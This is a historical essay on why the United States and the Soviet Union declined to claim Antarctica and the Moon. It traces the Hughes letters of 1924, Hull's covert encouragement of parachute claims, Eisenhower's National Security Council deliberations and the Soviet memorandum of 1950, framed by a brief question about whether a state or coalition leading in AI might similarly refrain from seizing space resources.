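# Why leading powers declined to claim Antarctica and the Moon, and whether an AI frontrunner would do the same in space

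## What counts as declining territory within reach?

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were the two powers best able to take territory in Antarctica and on the Moon, but neither took any. Antarctica's land still has no generally recognised owner. Both countries kept the right to make a claim there later, which Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 still protects. They gave up the right to claim any of the Moon when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first astronauts landed there.

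Powerful states have often taken land when they could, but the United States and the Soviet Union claimed neither Antarctica nor the Moon. A state, company or coalition with a long lead in artificial intelligence might one day be able to reach and use resources in space well before its rivals. Whether it would leave those resources alone may depend on whether it had reasons like those of the two superpowers. But the two cases are evidence only if the superpowers cared about the territory and could have taken it.

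### Seeing, claiming, occupying and reserving

A state can see land, claim it, occupy it, or reserve the right to claim it later. Lawyers treat these as separate acts, and Antarctica has an example of each.

Lieutenant Charles Wilkes of the US Navy led the first US government-sponsored Antarctic expedition between 1838 and 1842. He sighted land at many points along 1,500 miles of coast, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*. Such a discovery is a "basis of claim", a past act that a state could later use to support a claim it has not yet made. US explorers kept adding to these acts for more than a century. By 1957, according to the agency, they had given the United States a basis of claim to 80 percent of the continent.

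Sightings are awkward evidence, however. The British explorer James Clark Ross reported sailing over open water where Wilkes had placed land. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a talk for the State Department, credited Australian navigators with vindicating Wilkes after the Second World War, but that was about a hundred years after the dispute, too late to settle it when it mattered. Historians also disagree about who saw the continent first. British, American and Soviet writers each credited a captain from their own country, and the three captains sailed within about a year of one another.

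A territorial claim is a state's formal announcement that an area is under its sovereignty, and a state can make one without sending anyone there. On 29 March 1924 the French president issued a decree asserting control over Adélie Land, a piece of coast that Jules Dumont d'Urville had sailed along in 1840. That November France attached the land to its colony of Madagascar, about 8,000 miles away. France sent no expedition to back the decree and did not say where the territory ended (Kikkert 2015, *Grasping for the Ends of the Earth*).

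Occupying territory is harder than seeing a coast or raising a flag on it, because effective occupation means actual settlement or administration. The oldest Antarctic example is a weather station that a Scottish expedition set up in 1903 on Laurie Island, in the South Orkneys. The expedition handed it to the Argentine meteorological office in February 1904, and Argentina has staffed it ever since. Wilson (1964), in *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, called the station the strongest basis for Argentina's much larger claims. It was unclear how much land a single station could support. Kikkert and Lackenbauer (2014), in *Legal Appraisals of Canada's Arctic Sovereignty*, reprint a State Department memorandum of August 1926 that lists points international practice had left open, including what effective occupation consists of and how large an area one colony or military post can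 hold.

The remaining act is a reservation of rights, in which a state makes no claim now but gives up no right to make one later. In January 1934 the British ambassador in Washington complained about two American expeditions, led by Richard Byrd and Lincoln Ellsworth, in areas that Britain and New Zealand regarded as theirs. The Americans were running a post office with US stamps and had not applied for a radio licence or for permission to fly. The State Department ignored the complaints, thanked New Zealand for its help and reserved all rights that the United States or its citizens might have. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) identifies this as the first explicit American reservation. The formula then became routine in US correspondence about the continent, though the US government never specified which rights it meant.

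### Seven claims and a gap

Seven countries have announced Antarctic claims, and they rest them on different grounds. The dates below follow the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Claimant | Year of claim | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908 | Discovery, then administration from the Falkland Islands |
| New Zealand | 1923 | A sector running south to the Pole |
| France | 1924 | Discovery by Dumont d'Urville |
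| Australia | 1933 | A sector running south to the Pole |
| Norway | 1939 | Early use by Norwegian whalers |
| Chile | 1940 | Inheritance from Spain; a sector to the Pole |
| Argentina | 1943 | Occupation of Laurie Island; a sector to the Pole |

The sector principle came from the Arctic. Early in the twentieth century, a Canadian senator, Pascal Poirier, argued that a country whose territory extends towards the pole has a right to all the land between that territory and the pole. This produces wedge-shaped claims, and six of the seven Antarctic claims have that shape. The exception is Norway, which left the northern and southern limits of its claim vague, apparently to avoid weakening its position in the Arctic. The principle suits Antarctica poorly because Arctic islands lie close to the mainlands whose governments claim them, whereas an ocean separates Australia or New Zealand from its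 wedge.

Governments could draw such wedges without knowing much about what was inside them. Read literally, the British letters patent of 1908 included part of the South American mainland and Tierra del Fuego, and Britain had to issue a corrected version in 1917.

The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America and is the warmest and most accessible part of the continent. When Wilson wrote, the four countries with the most at stake there could not agree on its name. The British called it Graham Land, Americans the Palmer Peninsula, Argentines Tierra San Martín and Chileans Tierra O'Higgins.

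On the Pacific side, by contrast, no state has formally claimed the large sector between 90 and 150 degrees west, most of which is the remote plateau of Marie Byrd Land. Wilson reports that the claimant states openly wanted the United States to take it, and he gives a reason why Washington did not. American explorers had been all over the continent, and some of the land they had seen was more accessible and more valuable than the plateau. Claiming only the unclaimed sector would have looked like quietly surrendering American rights everywhere else, but claiming the better land would have started a quarrel with several friendly countries.

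### The Hughes letters of 1924

The United States had a legal argument against everyone's claims before it planned to make a claim of its own. Charles Evans Hughes, Secretary of State from 1921 to 1925, set out the argument in the spring of 1924 in two letters answering unsolicited questions.

In February Helmer Bryn, the Norwegian envoy in Washington, wrote to Hughes about the explorer Roald Amundsen, who was preparing to fly across the unknown part of the Arctic Ocean between Alaska and Spitsbergen. An American newspaper had reported that the United States could claim whatever Amundsen found. Bryn corrected this, saying that Amundsen would of course take possession of any new land for the King of Norway.

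At about the same time, Anson Prescott, the secretary of the Republican Publicity Association, wrote to Navy Secretary Edwin Denby. Denby had told the press in January that the navy should photograph the unexplored Arctic and plant the American flag there before anyone else did. Prescott asked about that plan and about the legal status of Wilkes Land, the Antarctic coast that Wilkes had sighted. The navy considered Wilkes Land American but passed the legal question to the State Department.

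Officials there disagreed over what to say. Kikkert describes how Lawrence Martin, a geographer in the department, proposed that Washington organise a treaty for each polar region, giving all interested countries access for commerce. His superiors rejected this in favour of an argument by A. B. Haupt, of the Solicitor's Office, that the ordinary rules for acquiring territory, which required occupation, should apply at the poles much as they did elsewhere. The department could therefore answer Norway, and protect any American rights, merely by pointing out that Amundsen could not acquire land by flying over it.

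Hughes's reply to Norway, dated 2 April, followed that advice. He wrote that in earlier centuries a discoverer's acts had founded rights if settlement followed at some uncertain later time, but that nobody could acquire such rights any longer. A discoverer's act, even with a formal taking of possession, now "would have no significance, save as he may herald the advent of the settler". Where the climate made settlement impossible, as in the polar regions, he added, such an act gave only weak support to a claim of sovereignty.

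Hughes put the same rule more simply in his letter to Prescott on 13 May, writing that discovery gives no valid title without actual settlement. He then applied the rule to the United States, reviewing the American record in the Antarctic, including the voyages of Wilkes and of the sealer Nathaniel Palmer, and observing that the government had never followed them with an official claim. He added that without an act of Congress asserting dominion over Wilkes Land, his department would be reluctant to say that the country had sovereignty there.

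No American had settled in Antarctica, so under Hughes's rule the United States owned none of it, no matter how much its sailors had seen. Muntean takes this consistency seriously, and US conduct over the next few years supports him. Before Byrd's flight to the South Pole in 1929, the US consul general in Wellington had instructions to tell New Zealand that the expedition was private and scientific. Byrd saw far more territory than earlier explorers, and President Hoover congratulated him but claimed none of it.

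Some legal scholars have thought the rule a blunder. F. M. Auburn, whom Kikkert quotes, complained that it cast doubt on everyone's claims without benefiting the United States, and that it later worked against American interests by setting a higher standard than the actual claimants met. His second point has some force. While Washington was insisting on settlement, the State Department estimated in a 1926 memorandum that governments had annexed half of the total polar area by proclamation, with no physical act of occupation.

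The rule may have benefited the United States. By 1924 Britain, New Zealand and France had announced Antarctic claims and the United States had none, so Washington gave up little at the time by adopting a rule that put every rival's title in doubt. The historian Gordon Henderson has defended it as a stopgap that gave an inexperienced department time to work out a policy. The Antarctic scholar Robert Hall sees it as more ambitious, a polar version of the Open Door policy, under which the United States had sought access to Chinese markets while opposing annexations by other powers. Both readings fit the letters, and under neither was Hughes's rule an act of self-denial.

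The rule also allowed a country to claim land that it settled. Wilson notes that the two bases Byrd set up on a government expedition in 1939 were meant to be permanent, and might have given the United States a right to claim in the spirit of Hughes's letters. They closed in 1941 because of the war. It was odd for the United States to reserve rights based on discovery, because if Hughes was correct, Wilkes's discoveries had given it none. The reservations of 1934 and after make more sense as a precaution, in case other governments never accepted the rule and claims without settlement became valid title. In 1963 Reynolds described the settled American position as recognising no claims, making none for the moment, and reserving all rights.

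### A test for restraint

A case counts as real restraint when it meets four conditions: the power could have claimed the territory, it knew that it could, someone its government listened to had proposed doing so, and the government refused.

"Could" here means that the power was able to announce a claim and enforce it against others, whether or not a court would have approved. A government's own legal doubts are better treated as one possible reason for refusing than as inability, since seven states claimed Antarctic land on grounds that Hughes rejected. If legal doubt counted as inability, Hughes's letters alone would show that the United States could not claim Antarctica, and no American decision about it would count as evidence.

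Wrangel Island, off the Siberian coast, seems closer to a case of true inability. In 1924 the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson was urging Washington to claim it, and an American businessman, Carl Lomen, had bought Stefansson's rights and kept a party there. State Department officials thought that the United States had rights to the island, but when a Russian gunboat removed Lomen's party that summer, the department said nothing in public. Washington had in effect declined Stefansson's proposal, but the island was barely within American reach because the Soviet Union was ready to use force so close to its own shore.

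Requiring a live proposal excludes cases where a country left land unclaimed because it wasn't interested. According to the 1926 memorandum, from the polar expeditions of the mid-nineteenth century until 1924, no Secretary of State claimed any polar land outside Alaska or objected when another country did, even where Americans had got there first. The memorandum describes this as complacency. The eighty years in which the United States didn't claim Wilkes Land are therefore almost no evidence of restraint, because for most of that time hardly anyone in the government proposed claiming it.

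The four conditions do not include motive. A government that refuses to claim territory because a claim would cost too much or offend its allies counts as declining, as does one that refuses on principle. Motives matter for the later question of whether somebody else would share them.

The United States in Antarctica meets the test best. By the late 1950s it had a year-round station at the South Pole, aircraft that could reach any point on the continent, and a basis for claiming four-fifths of it. Its officials had secretly considered a claim for some twenty years before President Eisenhower decided in 1958 to pursue a treaty instead. The one qualification is that the United States reserved its rights, so it postponed a claim without renouncing it.

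The Soviet Union took much the same public position and had its own rival discoverer, the naval officer Fabian von Bellingshausen. Showing that it refused to make a claim is harder, because that requires evidence that somebody in Moscow wanted one and lost the argument, not just the absence of an announcement.

The Moon poses a different difficulty, because the two powers renounced claims to it in 1967, before either could land a person there, let alone keep one there. The renunciation was complete and bound both for the future, which no Antarctic reservation did. Either government could have proclaimed a claim, much as France did for Adélie Land, but neither could have occupied any territory. Live proposals to claim the Moon are also harder to find than the American plans for Antarctica. The two powers mostly gave up a prospect, at a time when each had reason to fear that the other might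 get there first.

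## Why did the United States prepare an Antarctic claim and not announce it?

In June 1957 President Eisenhower approved a secret policy to announce the United States' whole Antarctic claim after the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a research programme that brought twelve countries to Antarctica between July 1957 and December 1958. By 1957 American officials had spent about twenty years adding to the country's basis of claim. Senior officials had proposed several times to turn it into an actual claim, but the government had put off the announcement each time.

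### Claims by parachute

The State Department's reply to Britain in February 1934 reserved American rights but committed the United States to nothing. In a second reply that November, Muntean reports, the department added that it could not admit that sovereignty came from "mere discovery unaccompanied by occupancy and use", repeating Secretary Hughes's rule of 1924. Over the next few years, though, the department encouraged American explorers to collect claims that could not establish sovereignty under that rule.

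In 1936 Congress awarded the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth a gold medal for claiming about 350,000 square miles of Antarctica, between 80 and 120 degrees west, for the United States. The government did nothing to make that claim official. Muntean thinks it was content to let private citizens make claims and to decide later whether to support them.

Two years later Secretary of State Cordell Hull took a more active part. Ellsworth was planning another expedition, and in June 1938 his brother-in-law, Joseph Ulmer, told the State Department that Ellsworth would claim new territory for the United States if the government wanted him to. Ulmer implied that Ellsworth would also take hints about where to go. Officials answered that they could not make such suggestions to a private expedition.

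Hull then wrote to the American consul in Cape Town, where Ellsworth's ship was heading. In the letter, which the State Department later published as *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Capetown (Denby)*, he asked the consul to advise Ellsworth in strict confidence. Hull wrote that it seemed appropriate for Ellsworth to claim any undiscovered land he explored, photographed or mapped, even inside a sector another country had claimed, although unclaimed land was preferable. Ellsworth could drop written claims by parachute and publish the text afterwards with the latitude and longitude. As a British precedent, Hull cited Sir Hubert Wilkins, who was reportedly joining Ellsworth's expedition and had once dropped a flag and a document over Charcot Island because landing was too risky.

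Ellsworth was to make these claims as an American citizen, without hinting that the U.S. government knew or approved. The government could then decide for itself what to do. Hull would not let Ellsworth have the advice in writing.

Ellsworth then claimed 80,000 square miles. In January 1939 Hull told reporters that he was not prepared to comment, according to *Antarctic Claims of U.S*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. That same month the US ambassador in Paris told France in a diplomatic note that mere discovery did not confer sovereignty over Adélie Land. That standard would also rule out Ellsworth's claim, which he made by dropping a note from an aircraft.

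### Byrd's expeditions

Also in January 1939, the State Department gave President Roosevelt a report with five reasons to seriously consider making claims in both polar regions. The reasons, which Muntean quotes from Hull's memoirs, were the development of flying across the Arctic, reports of valuable minerals and fuel in the Antarctic, the strategic interest of the War and Navy Departments, the efforts of seven other governments to firm up their polar claims, and recent enquiries from the German and Japanese embassies. Only the reports of minerals and fuel concerned what Antarctic land might contain, and nobody had confirmed them.

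Roosevelt responded with an expedition. In April, according to Papers Past's *Antarctic Resources*, an unnamed "prominent member of the Government" explained to the press that there would have to be an international conference on the claims sooner or later, and that the United States wanted to "fasten down" its own position first. By July newspapers were reporting that Richard Byrd would go south to claim about 675,000 square miles and forestall Germany. According to Papers Past's *To Forestall Germany*, the area included more than 1,000 miles of coast directly south of Cape Horn, and Byrd believed that it held valuable minerals and sites for air bases.

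Byrd's expedition, the US Antarctic Service, was his first with federal funding. It set up bases on the Palmer Peninsula and the Ross Ice Shelf, mapped widely, and left American flags and benchmarks throughout the territory, according to a history by the American Polar Society. But the United States did not make the claim the newspapers expected. In August 1939 Sumner Welles, the Acting Secretary of State, instructed US diplomats in the Americas to repeat the usual reservation of rights.

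Nobody seems to have decided against a claim in 1939. If the official who spoke in April was right, the plan was to gather evidence for a claim and then use it to bargain at a conference. But Byrd's bases closed in 1941 because of the war, and the conference the official expected did not meet.

After the war the navy resumed the work on a larger scale. Operation Highjump, in 1946 and 1947, was the largest expedition that any country had sent to Antarctica. The navy wanted to train men and test equipment in the cold, but it also aimed to consolidate and extend American sovereignty, even though the government had never asserted any. According to an internal document of 1947, Americans had claimed large parts of the continent, privately or on official expeditions, but their government had not. Byrd kept lobbying for more expeditions until he died in 1957, and The Arctic Institute credits him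 with several government ventures, some of which came to nothing.

### Trusteeship and condominium, 1948

By the end of 1947 the State Department wanted to settle the whole question of Antarctic sovereignty, largely because three friendly countries, Britain, Argentina and Chile, were quarrelling over the peninsula. Jason Kendall Moore (1999) argues in *Tethered to an iceberg* that officials worried about the Soviet Union in Antarctica but saw this escalating conflict as a more immediate danger, and that Washington also hoped to gain prestige by arranging a harmonious settlement.

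The department asked the armed services and the Interior and Commerce Departments for their views on a new policy. Three options were under discussion. Antarctica could become a trusteeship, which one or more states would administer under United Nations supervision. It could become a condominium, in which the interested states would pool their claims and hold sovereignty jointly. Or the United States could announce its own claims and propose that a court settle the whole dispute.

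The replies differed. In *The Secretary of the Interior (Krug) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Krug (1948) favoured a trusteeship, provided the United States got its fair share of the continent's resources. He also thought the United States should assert its claims "as effectively as possible", because his department's main interest was those resources.

Forrestal (1948) gave the military's answer in April, in *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw little strategic value in Antarctica at the time but thought no one could predict its future value. He raised two military concerns. If the United States lost the use of the Panama Canal in a war, its ships would have to go round Cape Horn, where an enemy on the nearby Antarctic coast could threaten them. An arrangement in Antarctica might also set a precedent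 that damaged American interests in the Arctic, where there might still be undiscovered land.

Forrestal opposed a trusteeship because he doubted that it could keep the Soviet Union out. He would have accepted a condominium without the Soviets, but he objected that a condominium pools claims without testing whether they are valid. If Moscow claimed two islands off the Antarctic coast, Peter I Island and Alexander I Land, it would have much the same ground for joining as everyone else, however weak its title. If the State Department thought it had to settle the matter now, he preferred to press American claims and go to court. Otherwise, he suggested further study.

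The State Department pursued joint control. It first sounded out the claimant states about a trusteeship and, when that failed, sent all seven a draft agreement for a condominium. *Eight Power Control Of Antarctica Proposed By America* (Papers Past) records that the department made the approach public in August without saying which form of internationalisation it had in mind. Chile had already objected. In October its foreign minister, German Riesco, told the American ambassador in Santiago, Claude Bowers, that no Chilean government could abandon its claims without a "serious collision with public opinion". Bowers (1948) reported that Chile would rather leave the settlement until the world crisis had passed.

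The condominium plan included an American claim, so it was not an early attempt by the United States to do without sovereignty in Antarctica. According to a 1957 State Department study, the United States would first have claimed the areas to which it had a right, to put itself on an equal footing with the other seven governments, and then merged its claim with theirs. The eight would have owned the continent together and excluded everybody else. When the plan failed, the American claim lapsed too.

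The United States then came to support Chile's idea of a moratorium, under which every government would keep its position and none would press a claim. Meanwhile, the three rivals, Britain, Argentina and Chile, eased tensions themselves. In January 1949 they told one another that they saw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees that season, apart from routine movements.

### "Before he bought a horse"

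Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and ordered a review of foreign policy, including Antarctic policy. In one early case, the explorer Finn Ronne proposed a new private expedition, and the State Department judged that it would strengthen the basis for an American claim and cause little diplomatic trouble. It noted that his chosen area was one of the two or three in Antarctica where American activity was least likely to annoy anyone, because hardly anyone could reach it from the sea.

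The wider review took over a year and produced a draft, NSC 5424, for the president's National Security Council (NSC). The Council's Planning Board, a committee drawn from the main departments, recommended that the United States soon announce a claim to part of Antarctica and then negotiate over the conflicts this would cause. Most of the board wanted a large claim. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) proposed a smaller one but won no support, least of all from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs. This account comes from Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, a study based on the declassified papers.

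The Council met on 15 July 1954, and Eisenhower opened the discussion by saying he wanted to go slowly. He thought that an early announcement would create more problems than it solved, and that past and present American activities were enough to keep alive an informal claim to large parts of the continent. Only Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, spoke up for the board's recommendation, and he wanted talks with Argentina and Chile at the time of the announcement. The others who had backed a claim said nothing. Dobransky suggests that they expected only a short delay.

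The next day Eisenhower approved NSC 5424/1, under which the United States would make no formal claim for now but would reassert its rights at a suitable later time. Dobransky stresses that nobody on the Council, including Eisenhower, opposed an eventual claim, and that they differed only over when to announce it. The policy paper described Antarctica as having little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance, but said that new knowledge or technology could make the continent much more important. Dobransky thinks this possibility drove American policy.

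The Council returned to the subject on 12 January 1956 with a revised draft that raised the choice between continuing to reserve rights and making formal claims. According to the State Department's published minutes, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Eisenhower interrupted the briefing and asked Alan Waterman, the head of the National Science Foundation, what the country could hope to get from claims in return for the expense of substantiating them.

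Waterman said the weather data would be very valuable but scientists knew very little about the continent's economic resources. Eisenhower suggested that even if there were minerals, the cost of extracting them would make their value highly doubtful. Waterman replied that it was hard to say, and a programme as short as the IGY was unlikely to settle the question.

When the briefing official pointed out that the draft did consider whether to make formal claims, Eisenhower answered that before he bought a horse he wanted to know what he would do with it besides feed it. He reminded the meeting that they had just discussed balancing the budget, and asked whether the costs of the Antarctic programme for the coming fiscal year were really the minimum.

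Admiral Donald Duncan, the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, said that they were. He said the programme cost so much partly because the policy did not define its objectives precisely, and nobody knew exactly what the United States would have to do to establish a claim. Duncan agreed with the president that the government should do nothing about claims until the IGY had revealed more about the continent's resources.

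Eisenhower ended by instructing the government to keep reserving every claim it might ultimately want to make, do what the IGY scientists needed, and explore with friendly countries whether a condominium was possible. The Council amended NSC 5424/1 to limit American expeditions and permanent stations to scientific purposes. The president had cut back the work of building a claim without giving up any right to make one.

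### A date for the claim

Sixteen months later the policy had moved back towards an announcement. In May 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)* (1957) presented the Planning Board with a draft policy that said, "The immediate question is not whether to assert a claim but when." The draft set 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended, as the tentative date.

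Two things had changed since 1956. Soviet scientists had arrived for the IGY, built stations in the sector Australia claimed, and looked likely to stay. India had also tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly and might try again. The drafters admitted that an American claim would not necessarily make the Soviets leave and could provoke a Soviet claim, but they thought it would put the United States in a better legal position to oppose a Soviet claim. Australia had suggested an American claim. Britain, Australia and New Zealand all seemed to want the United States to take the unclaimed sector and would not have minded a wider claim.

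The drafters recommended waiting until the end of the IGY because scientists and intelligence officials generally agreed that a hasty claim might wreck cooperation among the countries working in Antarctica, including the Soviet Union. But the United States was to be ready to publish its claim immediately if the Soviet Union announced one first or if UN action looked imminent.

They had not decided what to claim. The draft offered four options:

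- The United States could claim the unclaimed sector, together with the land south of Norway's claim, and reserve its rights elsewhere. With the seven existing claims, this would complete a circle round the continent, all of it in the hands of American allies.
- Where an American claim overlapped somebody else's, the two countries could administer the disputed area jointly.
- The United States could announce a claim and at the same time offer to merge it into a condominium of eight.
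- It could announce a claim and offer to take part in a UN trusteeship with the other seven.

Every option began with a formal American claim, followed by a plan for managing relations with the allies. The drafters wanted to begin talks with the seven claimant states at once to agree on timing and form. An Antarctic station needs two years' supplies in case a relief expedition fails, so if the government wanted to keep stations active after 1959 to support its claim, that year's supply expedition had to carry the extra stores.

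A revised version, NSC 5715, went to the full Council on 26 June 1957, and most of the recorded discussion was about saving money. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw no need to spend more on Antarctic science than the government wanted to, because the United States already had a good enough basis for its claims. Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations after the IGY. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about the expense. Percival Brundage, the budget director, called it a very bad time to stake out claims in Antarctica.

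Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant, answered by quoting paragraph 19 of the paper. Under that paragraph, the United States would wait until the IGY was no longer a major factor and then, after another review by the Council, announce its "total definitive" claim. The Council adopted the paper with minor amendments and agreed to consider cutting the number of stations and replacing permanent ones with expeditions. Eisenhower approved it as NSC 5715/1 and restricted its distribution to people who needed to know.

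Some outsiders guessed the policy. In December Thor Tollefson, a Republican congressman, urged the government to make a claim, warning that a hostile power near Cape Horn could threaten American shipping if the Panama Canal were destroyed. He said he believed Washington was delaying a claim until the IGY ended, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Urged To Stake Claims In Antarctic*.

### Which reasons held the claim back?

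The IGY is the reason officials stated most precisely, and it explains the wait after May 1957 well. It cannot explain the earlier delays, since nobody had planned an IGY when Hull wrote to Cape Town or when the condominium failed. In 1954 Eisenhower rejected an early announcement mainly because he thought it would cause trouble. Anyone who objected to a claim only because of the IGY would also have had no reason to object after it ended in December 1958.

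Money seems to have mattered most to Eisenhower, but announcing a claim costs almost nothing. The expense lay in the ships, aircraft and stations that would make it credible. When Dulles argued in 1957 that the existing basis for a claim was good enough, he was arguing for a cheaper programme. His reasoning also made a claim easier to announce, because the country would not have to spend much more on strengthening that basis first. The surviving minutes may also exaggerate the role of money. In the National Security Council's own copy of the minutes (1957), censors have blanked out several pages of the discussion on Antarctica, and what remains is mostly about the budget. The published minutes for January 1956 have a similar gap just after Dulles began to speak about the difficulties of making a claim.

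Nobody could tell Eisenhower what Antarctica's resources were worth, so the government had little reason to make a claim at the time. But the land might turn out to be valuable, which was a strong argument against giving up the right to claim it. The United States could meet both concerns by reserving its rights without making a claim. The Joint Chiefs had reasoned the same way about strategic value in 1948, when Forrestal wrote that the United States should relinquish its potential claims only if it later determined that Antarctica had no strategic value.

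Among the allies, Australia, Britain and New Zealand wanted an American claim, at least to the unclaimed sector, while Chile and Argentina were the most likely to resist sharing anything. The allies' own claims therefore made it harder to decide how much the United States should claim, more than they ruled out a claim.

The United States government never settled how much to claim. The State Department study of 1957 described it as reluctant to claim anything until it knew more precisely which areas it wanted. According to the study, one attraction of a condominium was that the United States would not have to decide at once on everything it might want. Officials who expected a claim also differed on its extent. In June 1957 Cutler spoke of a total, definitive claim. The following January Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, told the Joint Chiefs that the official directives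 were to claim the unclaimed areas and reserve rights elsewhere, while considering an international regime that would include the Soviet Union. Daniels had discussed this secretly with Britain, Australia and New Zealand in October.

At the same meeting, Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, warned that if the Soviets announced a claim now, the United States would not know which areas it should or could claim. The State Department's record, *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), also reports that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, worried about the navy's base at McMurdo, which was inside New Zealand's claim. He feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot".

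Uncertainty about which areas to claim was probably the main reason the claim went unannounced, because it lasted from the 1940s into 1958 and neither a better budget nor the end of the IGY would have removed it. But it held the government back only because waiting seemed safe. Eisenhower had said in 1954 that existing activities were enough to preserve American rights, and as long as his officials agreed, they could postpone the choice. Burke complained that the Soviet presence had made waiting less safe.

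### One century of consistent policy?

Muntean instead emphasises Hughes's letters of 1924, which he presents as the foundation of a century of American policy. He calls the twenty years of claim-building a "dalliance", during which the US government authorised acts that might support a claim but never disavowed Hughes's rule, publicly or internally. He sees Eisenhower's decision of 1958 as reaffirming the old policy.

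This describes fairly well what the United States told other governments. American diplomats said much the same thing in 1934 and 1939, and the government announced no claim in those years. It fits the secret papers less well. Hull encouraged a private citizen to make claims by parachute over unsettled land. In 1954 the Planning Board recommended a claim, and in 1957 the president approved a policy whose last step was to announce one, subject to a further review. Hughes's rule might have allowed a claim to the land around the year-round stations, but a claim on the scale of the May draft would have broken it. Much of the American basis for a claim consisted of flights and sightings, and the draft expressly listed areas based on "discovery".

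In *A 'sort' of self-denial* (2001), Moore gives a nearly opposite account of the 1950s. He argues that many officials thought a formal claim more important than scientific cooperation, that they had trapped themselves by repeating Hughes's position for so long, and that they ended in "policy-making paralysis". Murphy's warning in January 1958 supports the description of paralysis. The idea of a trap is harder to confirm, because nobody in the released minutes of 1956 and 1957 gives Hughes's position as a reason not to make a claim. Paralysis also seems too strong a word for Eisenhower, who knew in 1954 and 1956 that he was choosing to wait and explained why.

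Until 1958, the United States was postponing a claim rather than renouncing it. The Planning Board's 1954 recommendation shows that a live proposal had reached the president, which is one of the conditions for counting a case as restraint. It is less clear that he refused it, because although Eisenhower declined to claim territory in 1954 and 1956, the policy in force at the end of 1957 still provided for announcing a claim after the IGY.

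## Why did the Soviet Union claim nothing in Antarctica?

The Soviet Union never announced an Antarctic claim, although by early 1958 only the United States was more active on the continent. It recognised no other country's claim and insisted on taking part in any settlement. Its reasons for not making a claim are less certain than Eisenhower's. The fullest analysis from the time is an American intelligence estimate, and historians who have since used Russian archives have written more about ships and stations than about sovereignty.

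### The note of 1939 and the whaling fleet

In the early 1930s, scientists at the Arctic institute in Leningrad planned a Soviet expedition to Antarctica. A whaling fleet would carry them south, and a party would spend a year on Peter I Island, which Fabian von Bellingshausen had discovered for Russia in 1821. The plan failed because the Soviet Union had no diplomatic missions in the southern hemisphere and so could not arrange for its ships to take on fuel, water and food in New Zealand or Chile. Lukin (2015), who headed the Russian Antarctic Expedition, describes the episode in *Pervye shagi AANII v Antarktike*, a history of the institute's first Antarctic work. He drew on state directives that earlier histories had left out.

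Norway claimed Peter I Island in 1931 and Queen Maud Land, on the mainland, by decree on 14 January 1939. The Soviet government sent Norway a note of protest on 27 January 1939. The Spectator (1950) linked the note to the decree on Queen Maud Land, while *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950*, an English translation with editors' comments, says that the note contested the annexation of Peter I Island. The dates suggest that the decree prompted the protest, even if Moscow's concern was the island.

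Russian writers have since read the note more generously. Sokratova and Savatyugin (2016), in *O podgotovke otechestvennykh issledovanii Antarktidy v seredine XX veka*, say that the Soviet Union used it to proclaim that Antarctica should belong to all mankind. The Soviet government's own, narrower summary, written eleven years after the note, said it had pointed out the illegality of settling separately which state the Antarctic belonged to. That is an objection to being left out, and it doesn't rule out a Soviet share.

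The Soviet Union gained a way to reach the Antarctic in December 1945, when the war's victors allotted it a captured German whaling factory ship, the *Wikinger* (Bulkeley 2010, *Cold war whaling*). Renamed *Slava*, the ship led a flotilla south in late November 1946, and from the 1947–48 season it carried scientists, whom Western governments regarded with suspicion. Gan (2009), in *The first practical Soviet steps towards getting a foothold in the Antarctic*, argues that Moscow also used its whaling to gain leverage in any future talks on governing the continent.

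### A new date for the discovery

The talks began without the Soviet Union in 1948, when the United States proposed its condominium to the seven claimant states. Lukin thinks the Soviet position was vulnerable because no Soviet scientist had worked on the continent itself, and foreigners did not count research done from a whaling fleet. He says this is why public organisations, above all the Geographical Society of the USSR, took the lead at first.

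The Society met in Leningrad on 10 February 1949. Its president, Lev Berg, said that Soviet interest in Antarctica was founded on its discovery by Bellingshausen and his second-in-command, Mikhail Lazarev. Citing foreign publications, he also told the members that the continent might be a treasure chest and could contain uranium. Kirwan (1949) reported in *Russia and Antarctica*, based on Soviet broadcasts, that the geographers had made an "insistent appeal" to their government to see that nobody decided Antarctica's future without the Soviet Union.

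Until that spring, Soviet accounts had dated the discovery of the continent to January 1821, when the expedition sighted Alexander I Land. On 31 March, seven weeks after the meeting, a historian at the Academy of Sciences told the Soviet news agency Tass that scholars had established that the discovery took place in January 1820. Toma noted the change in *Soviet Attitude Towards the Acquisition of Territorial Sovereignty in the Antarctic* (1956). The earlier date mattered to the Soviet argument because the British and American candidates for the first sighting had sailed at almost the same time. Bulkeley goes further, arguing that Soviet writers developed the story of a Russian first discovery to deal with the diplomatic problems of the 1940s.

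The new date could still be right, since historians sometimes reread old logbooks for political reasons and find something true. But the timing shows that Moscow, or people trying to help it, thought the existing record was too weak to support a demand for a say in decisions about Antarctica.

### The memorandum of June 1950

On 7 June 1950 the Soviet government sent a memorandum to the United States and six of the seven claimant states. It left out Chile because, Lukin explains, the two countries had no diplomatic relations. The Soviet government argued that the Russian navigators had been the first to reach Antarctica's shores and that their service was no less important than later explorations. It also cited current interests, noting that nine-tenths of the world's whale catch came from Antarctic waters, where Soviet fleets worked, and that weather observations there mattered to the northern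 hemisphere.

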